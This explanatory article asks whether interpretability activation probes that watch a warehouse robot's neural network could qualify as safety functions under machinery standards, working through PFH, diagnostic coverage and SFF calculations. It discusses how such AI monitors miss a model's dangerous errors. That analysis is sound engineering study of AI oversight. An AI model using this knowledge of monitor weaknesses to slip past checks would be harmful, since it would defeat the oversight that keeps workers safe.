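# Could interpretability-based monitors count as safety functions under machinery standards?

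## What are a safety function and an activation probe?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for control systems that people rely on to keep machinery from injuring them. These systems range from a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a guard door to a computer that limits a robot's speed. Functional safety standards grade them by how rarely they fail, and engineers have to support each grade with calculations and records of the design work.

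An activation probe is a small learned classifier from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It takes a model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as a coming failure. Learned models now control some robots, so a manufacturer could connect a probe's output to a robot's stop circuit. Whether a safety assessor could give that probe any credit depends on definitions that engineers wrote for relays, valves and conventional software.

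### Hazards, safe states and safety functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprints the main terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. To reduce risk, designers first try to design out the hazard, then add guards and protective devices where they cannot, and finally tell the user about any remaining risk. Functional safety belongs to the second step.

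A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state of a machine with respect to a specific hazardous event (the EU's Machinery Regulation has its own legal definition). The safe state is often, but not always, standstill. Rausand points out in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, if a robot is holding a crate overhead, cutting the power to its gripper may drop the crate on someone.

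The light curtain on a power press is an example of a safety function. It is a row of light beams across the opening where the operator feeds in the metal. Under the US rules in *Presence Sensing Devices*, a guide from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, the press must stop if a hand breaks a beam during the downstroke. The hazardous event is the press closing on the hand, the safe state is a stationary slide, and the safety function is everything that happens between the broken beam and the stop. The rules also set a minimum distance between the curtain and the tooling, so that the slide can stop before the hand reaches the tooling. If the curtain system fails, the press must still stop when required and must not begin another stroke until someone has fixed the failure.

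*Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides a function like this into subsystems: a sensor that detects the triggering event, logic that evaluates the signal, and the valves or contactors that act on the drive. A probe that requested a stop would have the same position as the light curtain, at the start of the chain.

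### Which standard applies, and how reliable the function must be

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems in every sector, from chemical plants to trains. Machinery has two standards of its own, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, both meant for safety functions that a machine uses frequently or continuously. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1, applies to any technology, including hydraulics and pneumatics. IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems (IEC, 2021), and Hauke and colleagues refer designers of such subsystems to IEC 61508. A neural network with a probe attached would surely count as complex.

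For machinery, all three standards rate a safety function by its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The two IEC standards sort safety functions into safety integrity levels (SIL), each covering a tenfold range of PFH. ISO 13849-1 sorts them into performance levels (PL), from a (the weakest) to e. IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which the machinery standards omit on the assumption that no machine poses risks high enough to need it.

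| PL | Corresponding SIL | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Average interval between dangerous failures, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

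The PFH of a whole safety function is the sum of the PFH values of its subsystems. Suppose the sensor, the logic and the valves each have a PFH of 4 × 10⁻⁷. Each is in the PL d band, but the sum is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the whole function in PL c. Hauke and colleagues explain that a function also cannot have a higher PL than its lowest-graded subsystem, even if the sum is low enough, because a PL depends not only on PFH but also on how the designers developed the software and what they did to prevent design errors.

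ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree for working out the level a safety function needs, rather than prescribing a level for each function. The tree has three questions: whether the injury could be irreversible, whether someone is in the danger zone often or for long periods (for instance, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether the person can still avoid the accident. Hauke and colleagues apply it to a paper-cutting guillotine. An injury could be irreversible, the operator's hands are constantly near the blade, and there is hardly any chance of pulling them away, so the result is PL e. IEC 62061 determines the level by adding scores for exposure, probability and avoidability. In a worked example in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide from a maker of safety controls, the scores total 14 and the function needs SIL 3 or PL e.

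Robot builders can usually skip this exercise, because ISO 10218 gives them levels to start from. It is a "type-C" standard, meaning one for a particular kind of machine, and its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), takes precedence over the general standards where they differ. The 2011 edition required PL d for nearly all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of the second part, on complete robot applications, lists the safety functions with a default level for each. A protective stop, the kind a light curtain triggers, needs PL d or SIL 2, while an emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1. A designer may depart from a default only if a more comprehensive risk assessment justifies it. Both parts have been harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed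 to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

The first part, which covers the robot itself, now distinguishes two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reviews the final draft for Inail, the Italian workplace insurance institute. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N, and its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All other robots are Class II, and their safety functions need PL d or SIL 2 with an architecture that tolerates a single fault. The 2025 edition adds an alternative that does not require this architecture, provided the PFH stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one dangerous failure in 260 years. If the robot's base moves, its mass counts towards the 10 kg, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to be Class II.

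### Random and systematic failures

PFH counts only dangerous failures, which stop a safety function from working when needed or make it less likely to work. A safe failure triggers the function when it isn't needed. A light curtain has failed dangerously if its output sticks at "clear", but safely if it sticks at "interrupted", which only halts production. Whether a failure is dangerous depends on how the component is used. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a valve that fails to close, which is dangerous if the safety action is to close the valve and safe if the action is to open it.

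The cause of a failure matters even more here than its effect. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time through physical degradation, such as fatigue or corrosion. Failure times across a large batch of relays still follow a statistical distribution, so engineers can give a relay a failure rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design or software error, and only a change to the design or process removes it. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector mounted in the wrong place. It may never detect smoke even though every part works, and replacing it with a new detector in the same spot would not fix the problem.

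The standards account for random hardware failures in a calculation, where redundancy and diagnostic coverage (the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic online tests detect) lower the PFH. For systematic failures, ISO 13849-1 lists measures for avoiding and controlling them, and Hauke and colleagues describe this side of the assessment as purely qualitative. A function has to pass both parts. Hauke and colleagues say that failure figures are of little use if somebody installs the product in an environment it was never designed for. They also acknowledge that redundancy and testing, which engineers introduced for random failures, can help against systematic ones.

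In practice, the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Lundteigen notes that manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their published failure rates, yet failures in operation often have systematic causes. Maintenance crews rarely have time to remove every root cause, so the same faults recur at irregular intervals, and failure rates estimated from field data commonly include them. This practice could be cited to support assigning a failure rate to a neural network's mistakes, but it only makes allowance for imperfect repair, and Lundteigen still classifies software errors as systematic.

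A robot run by a neural network can fail in both ways. If a memory chip degrades and corrupts one of the network's weights, that is a random hardware failure. If the hardware works but the network fails to detect a crouching worker in a dark jacket, that is a systematic failure by the definition above, because the same weights and the same image will produce the same mistake on this robot and every copy of it until someone retrains or redesigns the network. Some models draw random numbers while choosing an action, which makes the outcome vary from run to run, but the cause is still in the weights.

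### A warehouse arm and its probe

One example is a robot arm on a mobile base that picks goods off shelves in a warehouse where people also work. A vision-language-action model, a single neural network, turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the blue box on the cart") into arm motions. Ten times a second, a probe scores one layer of this network and requests a stop if it predicts that the arm will enter a person's space. The hazardous event is the arm striking someone, and the safe state is the arm at standstill with the load still in its grip. Because its base moves, the robot is almost certainly Class II, and the default for its protective stop is PL d or SIL 2.

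The monitored model is the network the probe reads, and like other neural networks it computes in layers. Each layer combines a list of input numbers using weights fixed during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are the activations. In a large model, each word of the instruction and each patch of the image can have several thousand activations per layer, so whoever builds the probe picks one position, or averages over many, to get a single vector **h**. They also choose the read-out layer, from which the probe takes its input, usually by trying several and keeping the one that gives the best predictions.

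Training starts with labelled examples. The builders run the arm through many episodes, in simulation or with dummies standing in for people, and save **h** every tenth of a second. Each saved vector gets the label y = 1 if the arm entered a person's space within, say, the following second, and y = 0 if it did not. A linear probe then has very little to learn: a weight vector **w**, with one weight per activation, and a single number b. Its score is

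s = **w** · **h** + b

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. With three activations **h** = (2, −1, 0.5), weights **w** = (0.8, 0.4, −1) and b = −0.3, the score is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4. A common way to find **w** and b is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts **w** and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over all the examples. This penalty is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Training the probe doesn't change the monitored model's weights. A probe for a layer with 4,096 activations has only 4,097 learned numbers and takes almost no time to run.

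Finally, the probe needs a threshold. It signals a stop whenever s reaches the threshold, so with a threshold of 0, the score of 0.4 would halt the arm. The builders should set the threshold on one set of episodes and measure the results on another, using neither set for training. Each episode must go entirely into one set, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and splitting them between sets would amount to testing the probe on its own training data.

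Two numbers describe how well the probe works. The miss rate is the share of the monitored model's dangerous errors for which the probe raises no alarm in time. If the model makes 200 such errors in testing and the probe catches 180 of them in time, the miss rate is 10%. The alarm must come early enough for the arm to stop before it reaches a person, which is also why a light curtain needs its minimum distance. Suppose the next score may take 0.1 seconds to arrive, the computer needs 0.05 seconds to process it, and braking takes 0.35 seconds. Stopping can then take 0.5 seconds in total, so an alarm 0.3 seconds before the arm reaches a person counts as a miss.

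The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless moments at which the probe raises an alarm. At ten scores a second, or 36,000 an hour, even a rate of 0.1% means about 36 false alarms an hour, although alarms in quick succession would merge into a single stop. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. False alarms are safe failures in the standards' terminology, but Hauke and colleagues warn that operators tend to bypass safety devices that get in the way of their work.

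## What jobs could a probe do in a machine's safety system?

The probe on the warehouse arm sends its alarm to a stop circuit, but that connection alone doesn't determine how an assessor would treat the probe. The manufacturer could present it as the detecting part of a safety function, as a diagnostic for a model that performs a safety function itself, as an extra measure that receives no safety credit, or as a tool for developing the robot. How much of the model the standards cover depends on which role the manufacturer chooses.

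The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into usage levels from A to D. Level A is for AI that runs inside a safety-related system, which is a system that carries out safety functions. The use is A1 if the AI can make the system's decisions automatically and A2 if it can't. The report's example of A2 is AI that performs diagnostics. Level B is for AI that engineers use only during development, with the same split into B1 and B2. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because something such as a hypervisor (software that isolates programs sharing a computer) keeps them separate.

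| Role of the probe | Example in the warehouse | Usage level | Layers of the model that become safety-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Triggers the protective stop that keeps the arm off people | A1 | Those up to the read-out layer |
| Diagnostic | Checks a model that is itself responsible for slowing the arm near people | A2, depending on how critical it is | All |
| Uncredited extra | Halts the arm early, so that a separate safety function has to act less often | C | None |
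| Development tool | Finds difficult scenes in test recordings | B1 or B2 | None through the probe |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it has no binding requirements, and it offers the levels only as an example of a classification. The levels also don't translate into SILs. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a guide from the certification company Nemko, lists the lack of SIL figures for AI among the report's limitations. ISO and IEC are working on a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Comments on the draft of its third part closed in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a listing from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

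The scheme does have one restriction that would affect a probe. Levels A1 to C allow only learning that ends before the machine goes into use, so a probe that kept adjusting its weights in the warehouse would fit nowhere but level D. (A second axis, the technology class, rates how far engineers can verify the AI with known methods.)

### The probe as detector

Here the manufacturer claims a safety function that stops the arm before it strikes someone, and the probe detects the danger. IEC TS 63394 (2023), a specification on applying the two machinery standards, has a category for such functions, which reduce the risks from failures of the ordinary machine control system. The usage level is A1 because the probe's output alone determines whether the arm stops.

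The specification also defines where the safety-related parts of a control system begin and end. They begin where the safety-related input signal originates, and they end at the output of the power control elements, such as the main contacts of a contactor (a heavy-duty relay that switches a motor's power). A light curtain produces its own input signal. The probe doesn't, because its input is a vector that the network has computed from a camera image. The signal therefore takes this path:

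camera → model layers up to the read-out layer → probe → stop circuit

These elements are in series, so a dangerous failure of any one disables the whole function. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty aisle, the network and the probe can work correctly and the arm will still hit a person who has just walked in. HSE's *Control systems*, the British safety regulator's guidance for chemical plants, treats every element that a safety function requires as safety-related, including the power supply. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?*, which reprints an IEC explanation, extends this to software and people. On this reading, the layers up to the read-out layer are safety-related, along with their weights and the software that runs them. The later layers don't carry the signal, but the probe can't detect errors that arise in them.

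The failure rates along the chain add up. In this example the contactor's figure comes from IEC TS 63394, which assumes one operation an hour, and the other figures are invented:

| Element | PFH |
|---|---|
| Camera | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Computer running the layers up to the read-out layer | 5.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Probe, on a small controller of its own | 0.10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Contactor | 0.77 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole chain | 6.87 × 10⁻⁷ |

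A manufacturer who counted only the probe and the contactor would get a PFH of 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the PL e band. The whole chain is in the PL d band, as the robot's protective stop requires, but it would still fail because it has no redundancy and its PFH is above the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ limit for robots without single-fault tolerance. The computer alone exceeds that limit. For the chain to pass, the computer would need a PFH below 2.56 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one dangerous failure in 446 years. Reading from an earlier layer would hardly help, since the probe would still depend on the same processor and memory.

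The contactor's dangerous failure rate depends on how often it switches. IEC TS 63394 calculates this rate as 0.1 × C / B₁₀D, where C is the number of operations per hour and B₁₀D is the number of operations after which 10% of such components have failed dangerously, here 1.3 million. One operation an hour gives a rate of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the probe raised 36 false alarms an hour and each opened the contactor, the rate would rise to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is too high for PL d even without counting failures of the camera or the computer, and the contactor would need replacing after about four years of non-stop running. So although each false alarm is a safe failure, many of them can make the stop circuit more likely to fail dangerously. A drive that stops electronically would avoid the wear.

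All of these rates are for hardware. The third edition of IEC 61508-1 is close to publication, and voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. Under the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the idea of a SIL can apply to hardware that runs any class of AI, so the arm's computer could conceivably be rated. The rating wouldn't cover a network's error in turning a clear image of a worker into activations typical of an empty aisle. That would be a systematic failure in a safety-related part, and the manufacturer would be accountable for how the network's layers got their weights.

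### Can the model stay outside the safety system?

Most manufacturers would surely prefer to leave the model as ordinary control equipment and certify only the probe and the stop circuit. IEC 61508 does let a control system stay undesignated, meaning that nobody has declared it safety-related, even when its failures trigger the safety functions. The conditions are in clause 7.5.2.4 of the first part, in the numbering of the first edition, which IEC (1997) circulated as a draft:

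- The manufacturer supports the dangerous failure rate it claims with operating experience from a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.
- The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- The manufacturer identifies all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and takes them into account in specifying the safety functions.
- The control system is separate and independent from the safety-related systems.

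The limit of 10⁻⁵ is the upper edge of the SIL 1 band. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate is claiming the reliability of a SIL and must meet the requirements for that SIL. A claim between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ makes the control system safety-related at SIL 1. HSE applies the same limit. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 also has a limit, in a sentence that Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls probably the most argued-over in that standard.

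The lowest dangerous error rate a manufacturer can claim for an uncertified vision-language-action model is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the manufacturer must support that claim with evidence. If dangerous errors occur at a constant rate, it takes about 300,000 error-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁵. A fleet of 100 robots could collect those hours in 125 days of round-the-clock work, but an assessor might reasonably ask for a fresh count after every retraining, because retraining changes the network's weights. Listing the foreseeable failure modes could be even harder, because a network that takes in camera images and free text can fail in ways nobody has anticipated, whereas a conventional controller has a finite set of outputs that can stick or drift.

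Even a model that reached 10⁻⁵ would be at least ten times worse than PL d requires, so the robot would still need a protective stop. If the probe is the detector for that stop, the model can't meet the separation condition, because its early layers serve both the ordinary controls and the safety function. Under Clause 7.5.2.5, the control system is then safety-related, so a manufacturer can't claim the probe as a detector and leave the model uncertified.

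Machinery practice is stricter about what counts toward risk reduction. IEC TS 63394 starts by assuming that the ordinary control system contributes nothing, however reliable it is. A better model improves the robot, but it doesn't lower the safety level required of the protective stop.

### Keeping the probe out of the safety function

The manufacturer can avoid these problems by protecting people entirely with a separate safety function, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm when someone comes too close. The probe then only halts the arm early in some cases where the scanner would otherwise have to act. This is usage level C, which covers AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act.

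Operator alarms in chemical plants are a close parallel to probes. HSE says these alarms aren't normally safety-related, though they let operators fix a problem before an automatic shutdown is needed. An alarm system and the operator who responds to it become safety-related once the plant claims they cut risk by more than a factor of ten. A probe with a 10% miss rate would be right at that threshold. But machinery has no comparable allowance, since under IEC TS 63394 only the safety function counts as reducing the risk.

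A rough calculation shows that reducing demands on the scanner has limited safety value. Suppose the arm heads for a person every 5 hours on average, and a probe catches 90% of these errors, so that the scanner has to stop the arm only every 50 hours. If the scanner has developed a dangerous fault that its self-tests don't detect, the next demand ends in a collision, on average 50 hours later instead of 5. The extra 45 hours prevent an accident only if somebody finds the fault in that time. Otherwise, the accident rate still depends almost entirely on how often the scanner fails. The probe could also increase the risk, because people have more reason to approach a robot that keeps stopping unnecessarily.

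If the probe can't stop anything and only writes its scores to a log on an isolated computer, it is level D. Once engineers use those scores to build a safety-related system, the probe becomes a development tool. They might run it over months of recordings, pick out the scenes with the highest scores and use them to test a person detector that will stop the arm. This use is level B1, because the finished detector makes decisions automatically. If the scenes only helped them improve a diagnostic that makes no such decisions, it would be B2. In either case, if the probe misses a hard scene, the test set won't include it, but other tests may still reveal the weakness.

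### The probe as a diagnostic

A manufacturer might go further and assign a safety function to the model, for instance by claiming that it always slows the arm to a harmless speed when a person is within reach. Every layer that helps to set the speed is then safety-related, and the probe's job is to detect when the model has missed a person. In IEC TS 63394, a diagnostic function detects faults in the safety-related control system and starts a specified reaction. A probe that monitors a controller with no designated safety function therefore isn't a diagnostic in the standards' sense, even if its makers call it one.

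A probe used as a diagnostic could be wired the same way as one used as a detector, but different events would count as failures. In the test, the model made 200 dangerous errors and the probe caught 180 of them in time. If the probe is a detector, the errors are demands on the safety function, which failed 20 times. If it is a diagnostic, the errors are themselves dangerous failures of the safety function, and the probe detected 180 of them.

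The two jobs also differ in when the machine may restart after an alarm. After a safety function has responded to a demand, the machine may restart as soon as conditions are safe, but after a diagnostic has found a dangerous fault in the safety-related control system, IEC TS 63394 accepts a restart only after repair. If a probe is the diagnostic, the fault it finds is in the network's weights, so switching the arm back on returns control to the network that has just made the mistake. Read strictly, the rule would keep the robot stopped until someone had retrained the model. A manufacturer could argue that a mistake in one scene isn't a fault of the whole system, but that is hard to reconcile with treating the mistake as a dangerous failure.

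A probe in this role may not belong in A2, the level for AI that can't make the system's decisions automatically. A probe that only lit a warning lamp would clearly qualify. But according to IEC TS 63394, test equipment at PL d has to bring the machine to a safe state itself and hold it there until someone clears the fault, so the probe decides when the arm stops.

A note to A2 in TR 5469 allows the evaluation to change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to functional safety or only a minor contributor. If the model overlooked a person once every 100 hours, the probe would have to miss fewer than one error in 10,000 to bring the rate of undetected errors below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Almost all of the risk reduction would then come from the probe, and an assessor would have good reason to evaluate it as strictly as a detector. If the model erred only 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per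 hour, a probe that caught 60% of the errors would be enough. Both calculations treat the network's mistakes as failures with a rate and the share the probe catches as diagnostic coverage, and it is doubtful that the standards allow either.

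## How do the standards calculate diagnostic coverage?

Diagnostic coverage is a ratio of failure rates. To calculate it for a part such as the warehouse arm's camera, engineers sort the part's possible failures into three groups and give each group a rate per hour:

- λS is the rate of safe failures.
- λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that an automatic test detects.
- λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that no automatic test detects.

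The total dangerous failure rate is λD = λDD + λDU, and diagnostic coverage is the detected share of it:

DC = λDD / λD

The rate of undetected dangerous failures is λDU = (1 − DC) × λD. According to the glossary entry *diagnostic coverage* from Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, IEC 61508 defines DC in terms of dangerous hardware failures.

Suppose a part has a λD of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Better tests change the undetected rate as follows:

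| DC | λDU (per hour) | Average interval between undetected dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 60% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 285 years |
| 90% | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 99% | 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

Raising diagnostic coverage (DC) from 90% to 99% cuts the rate of undetected dangerous failures tenfold, the same factor as going from no tests to 90%. The PFH of 10⁻⁷ for the camera in the arm's signal chain could come from a dangerous failure rate (λD) of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a DC of 90%.

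Detecting a fault is useful because someone or something can then respond. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from a group of equipment users, manufacturers and certifiers, gives the example of a process plant's shutdown system. It assumes that technicians test the equipment once a year and need 8 hours to repair a pressure transmitter. A fault that the automatic tests detect disables the transmitter for those 8 hours, while one they miss lasts half a year on average, about 550 times as long.

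The failure rates are only approximate. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* warns that rates for similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where the components are installed. For the part with a λD of 10⁻⁶ and a DC of 90%, the rate of undetected dangerous failures could therefore be anywhere from 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, which covers parts of the PL d and PL e bands.

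### Safe failure fraction

IEC 61508 also uses the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

The failure rates in the process-plant example show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Part | λS | λDD | λDU | DC | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 62% | 72% |
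| Processor module | 1.31 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Valve assembly | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 67% |

Automatic tests detect only 16% of the valve's dangerous failures, but its safe failure fraction (SFF) is 67% because most of its failures are safe. If the valve had twice as many safe failures, its SFF would rise to 80% even though it would fail dangerously just as often. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes failures that have no effect on the safety function, which would otherwise inflate the SFF further.

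The SFF matters because IEC 61508-2 uses it to limit the SIL that a manufacturer can claim. The limit also depends on hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults the hardware can have and still perform the function. There is a more lenient table for simple parts whose failure behaviour engineers fully understand. Anything with a microprocessor falls under this one:

| SFF | Tolerates no faults | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
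|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No SIL | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

IEC 62061 has a similar table that stops at SIL 3. *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, an article from the chipmaker Analog Devices, points out that better diagnostics can raise the maximum SIL for a non-redundant part from none to SIL 3. The part must still meet the PFH limit and the requirements on systematic failures.

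The arm's protective stop needs SIL 2, so a single computer in that function would need an SFF of at least 90%. Engineers who lack better data often assume that half of a component's failures are dangerous. The SFF is then 0.5 + 0.5 × DC, so the computer needs a DC of at least 80%. Without diagnostics, its SFF would be 50%, which is too low for any SIL.

### Averaging over several parts

ISO 13849-1 works with DC alone and sorts it into four bands:

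| Band | DC |
|---|---|
| None | Below 60% |
| Low | 60% to below 90% |
| Medium | 90% to below 99% |
| High | 99% or more |

The standard's simplified method then uses only the lowest value in each band, as Hauke and colleagues explain. It therefore treats a DC of 89% as 60%, and anything below 60% as zero.

A channel usually consists of several parts with different DC values, so the standard needs an average, DCavg. It weights each part by its mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), which is 1/λD, usually in years:

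DCavg = (DC₁/MTTFD₁ + DC₂/MTTFD₂ + …) / (1/MTTFD₁ + 1/MTTFD₂ + …)

Because 1/MTTFD is just λD, this is the original ratio again, with detected dangerous failures on top and all dangerous failures underneath. Here is the calculation for a channel with three parts:

| Part | MTTFD | DC | Dangerous failures per year | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 years | 99% | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
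| B | 50 years | 90% | 0.020 | 0.0180 | 0.0020 |
| C | 25 years | 60% | 0.040 | 0.0240 | 0.0160 |
| Total | | | 0.070 | 0.0519 | 0.0181 |

DCavg is 0.0519 / 0.070, or about 74%, which is in the low band. A plain average of the three percentages would have been 83%. Part C lowers the result because it fails most often and has the worst tests. It accounts for 88% of the undetected failures. A perfect test for part A would raise DCavg by only 0.1 percentage points, but raising part C's DC to 90% would bring DCavg to 91%, in the medium band.

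Hauke and colleagues warn that replacing an unreliable but well-tested part with a more reliable one can lower the average DC (DCavg). For example, a channel might have one part with an MTTFD of 25 years and a DC of 99%, and another with an MTTFD of 100 years and a DC of 60%, which gives a DCavg of 91%. If a designer replaces the first part with one that has the same DC but an MTTFD of 100 years, DCavg falls to 80% and the channel drops from the medium band to the low band, even though it now has slightly fewer undetected failures.

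### Categories B to 4

How much diagnostic coverage a design needs depends on its category, which is ISO 13849-1's term for its basic structure and response to faults. These are the requirements under the 2023 edition, as Hauke and colleagues set them out:

| Category | Structure | MTTFD of each channel | Diagnostic coverage | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | At least 3 years | No requirement | b |
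| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | At least 30 years | No requirement | c |
| 2 | One channel plus test equipment | At least 3 years | At least 60% for every part | d |
| 3 | Still works after any single fault, usually thanks to two channels | At least 3 years | At least 60% on average | e |
| 4 | As Category 3, but also detects single faults in time or withstands a build-up of undetected ones | At least 30 years | At least 99% on average | e |

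A designer finds the PL by combining the category, the DCavg band and the MTTFD on a chart in the standard. The standard's developers calculated the chart with Markov models (models of a system that moves between working and failed states at given rates). In 2026 ISO added a technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, on calculating PFH with such models. The standard caps the MTTFD of a channel at 100 years, or 2,500 years in Category 4, so that very reliable components can't make up for poor tests or a weak structure.

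Category 1 requires components that have worked well in similar uses or that meet recognised safety standards. Microprocessors and programmable controllers generally don't qualify because, as Hauke and colleagues explain, complex electronics fail in varied and partly unpredictable ways, and manufacturers change the hardware and software so often that new design errors are likely. Without diagnostics, the arm's single computer is therefore limited to Category B and a maximum of PL b, two levels below what the protective stop needs.

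The next step up is Category 2, whose rules changed in 2023. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the previous edition, describes a requirement to test the safety function as a whole. For a light curtain, a strict reading would mean briefly switching off the light source and checking that the contactor opens. That reading also implied a DC of 100%, although the standard asked for only 60%. The 2023 edition requires at least a partial test of the input, the logic and the output. If any of the three can't reach a DC of 60%, the design isn't Category 2, however high the average is. In the arm's signal chain, a contactor with no test would rule out Category 2 even if the camera and computer had excellent tests.

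The robot standard usually requires an architecture that tolerates a single fault, which Category 3 provides. Two copies of a program on one computer generally don't meet this requirement, because a single hardware fault can disable both. A single channel with very good monitoring can qualify if the test equipment has its own way of stopping the machine and does so before any single fault becomes dangerous.

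In principle, Category 4 tolerates the accumulation of undetected faults, but designers usually consider combinations of two. A note in the 2023 edition lets them ignore faults that are conceivable but practically irrelevant, provided they document the reasoning and have it verified.

### Where the figures come from

The preferred method in ISO 13849-1 is for the designer to find the matching test in Annex E, which lists common tests with an estimated DC for each, normally 0%, 60%, 90% or 99%. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a reset button, which can be credited with 90% if the controller accepts a reset only when the signal rises and then falls again between 0.2 and about 3 seconds later. A button that sticks down would fail this check, and so would a brief voltage spike.

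Other entries need more judgement. For example, fault detection by the process, where a fault becomes apparent because the machine stops working properly, can have a DC anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on the application. For programmable logic, claiming a DC above 60% also requires separate tests of the changeable memory, the fixed memory and the processor, each with a DC of at least 60%.

A more precise method is failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers list every way a component can fail, estimate a rate for each, and work out whether the failure would be dangerous and whether a test would detect it. For the arm's camera, the dangerous part of the analysis might look like this, with invented rates:

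| Failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Test | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture freezes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Each picture carries a new time stamp | Yes |
| Picture is missing | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Timer expects ten pictures a second | Yes |
| Data become corrupted | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Checksum | Yes |
| Lens slips out of focus | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | None | No |

The tests detect 9 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the DC is 90%. The result depends on the list being complete. If the engineers had forgotten the lens, they would have calculated 100%.

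Fault injection can check such a claim by experiment. Engineers cut a wire, short-circuit a pin or flip a bit in memory, and record whether the diagnostic responds. IEC 61508-2 recommends this when the required DC is 90% or more. For engineers to be 95% confident that the DC is at least 99%, the diagnostic would have to detect about 300 injected faults in a row. The engineers would also have to inject fault types in the same proportions as they occur in service, since testing mostly memory faults would reveal little about a computer whose power supply fails more often than its memory.

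### Conditions on the tests

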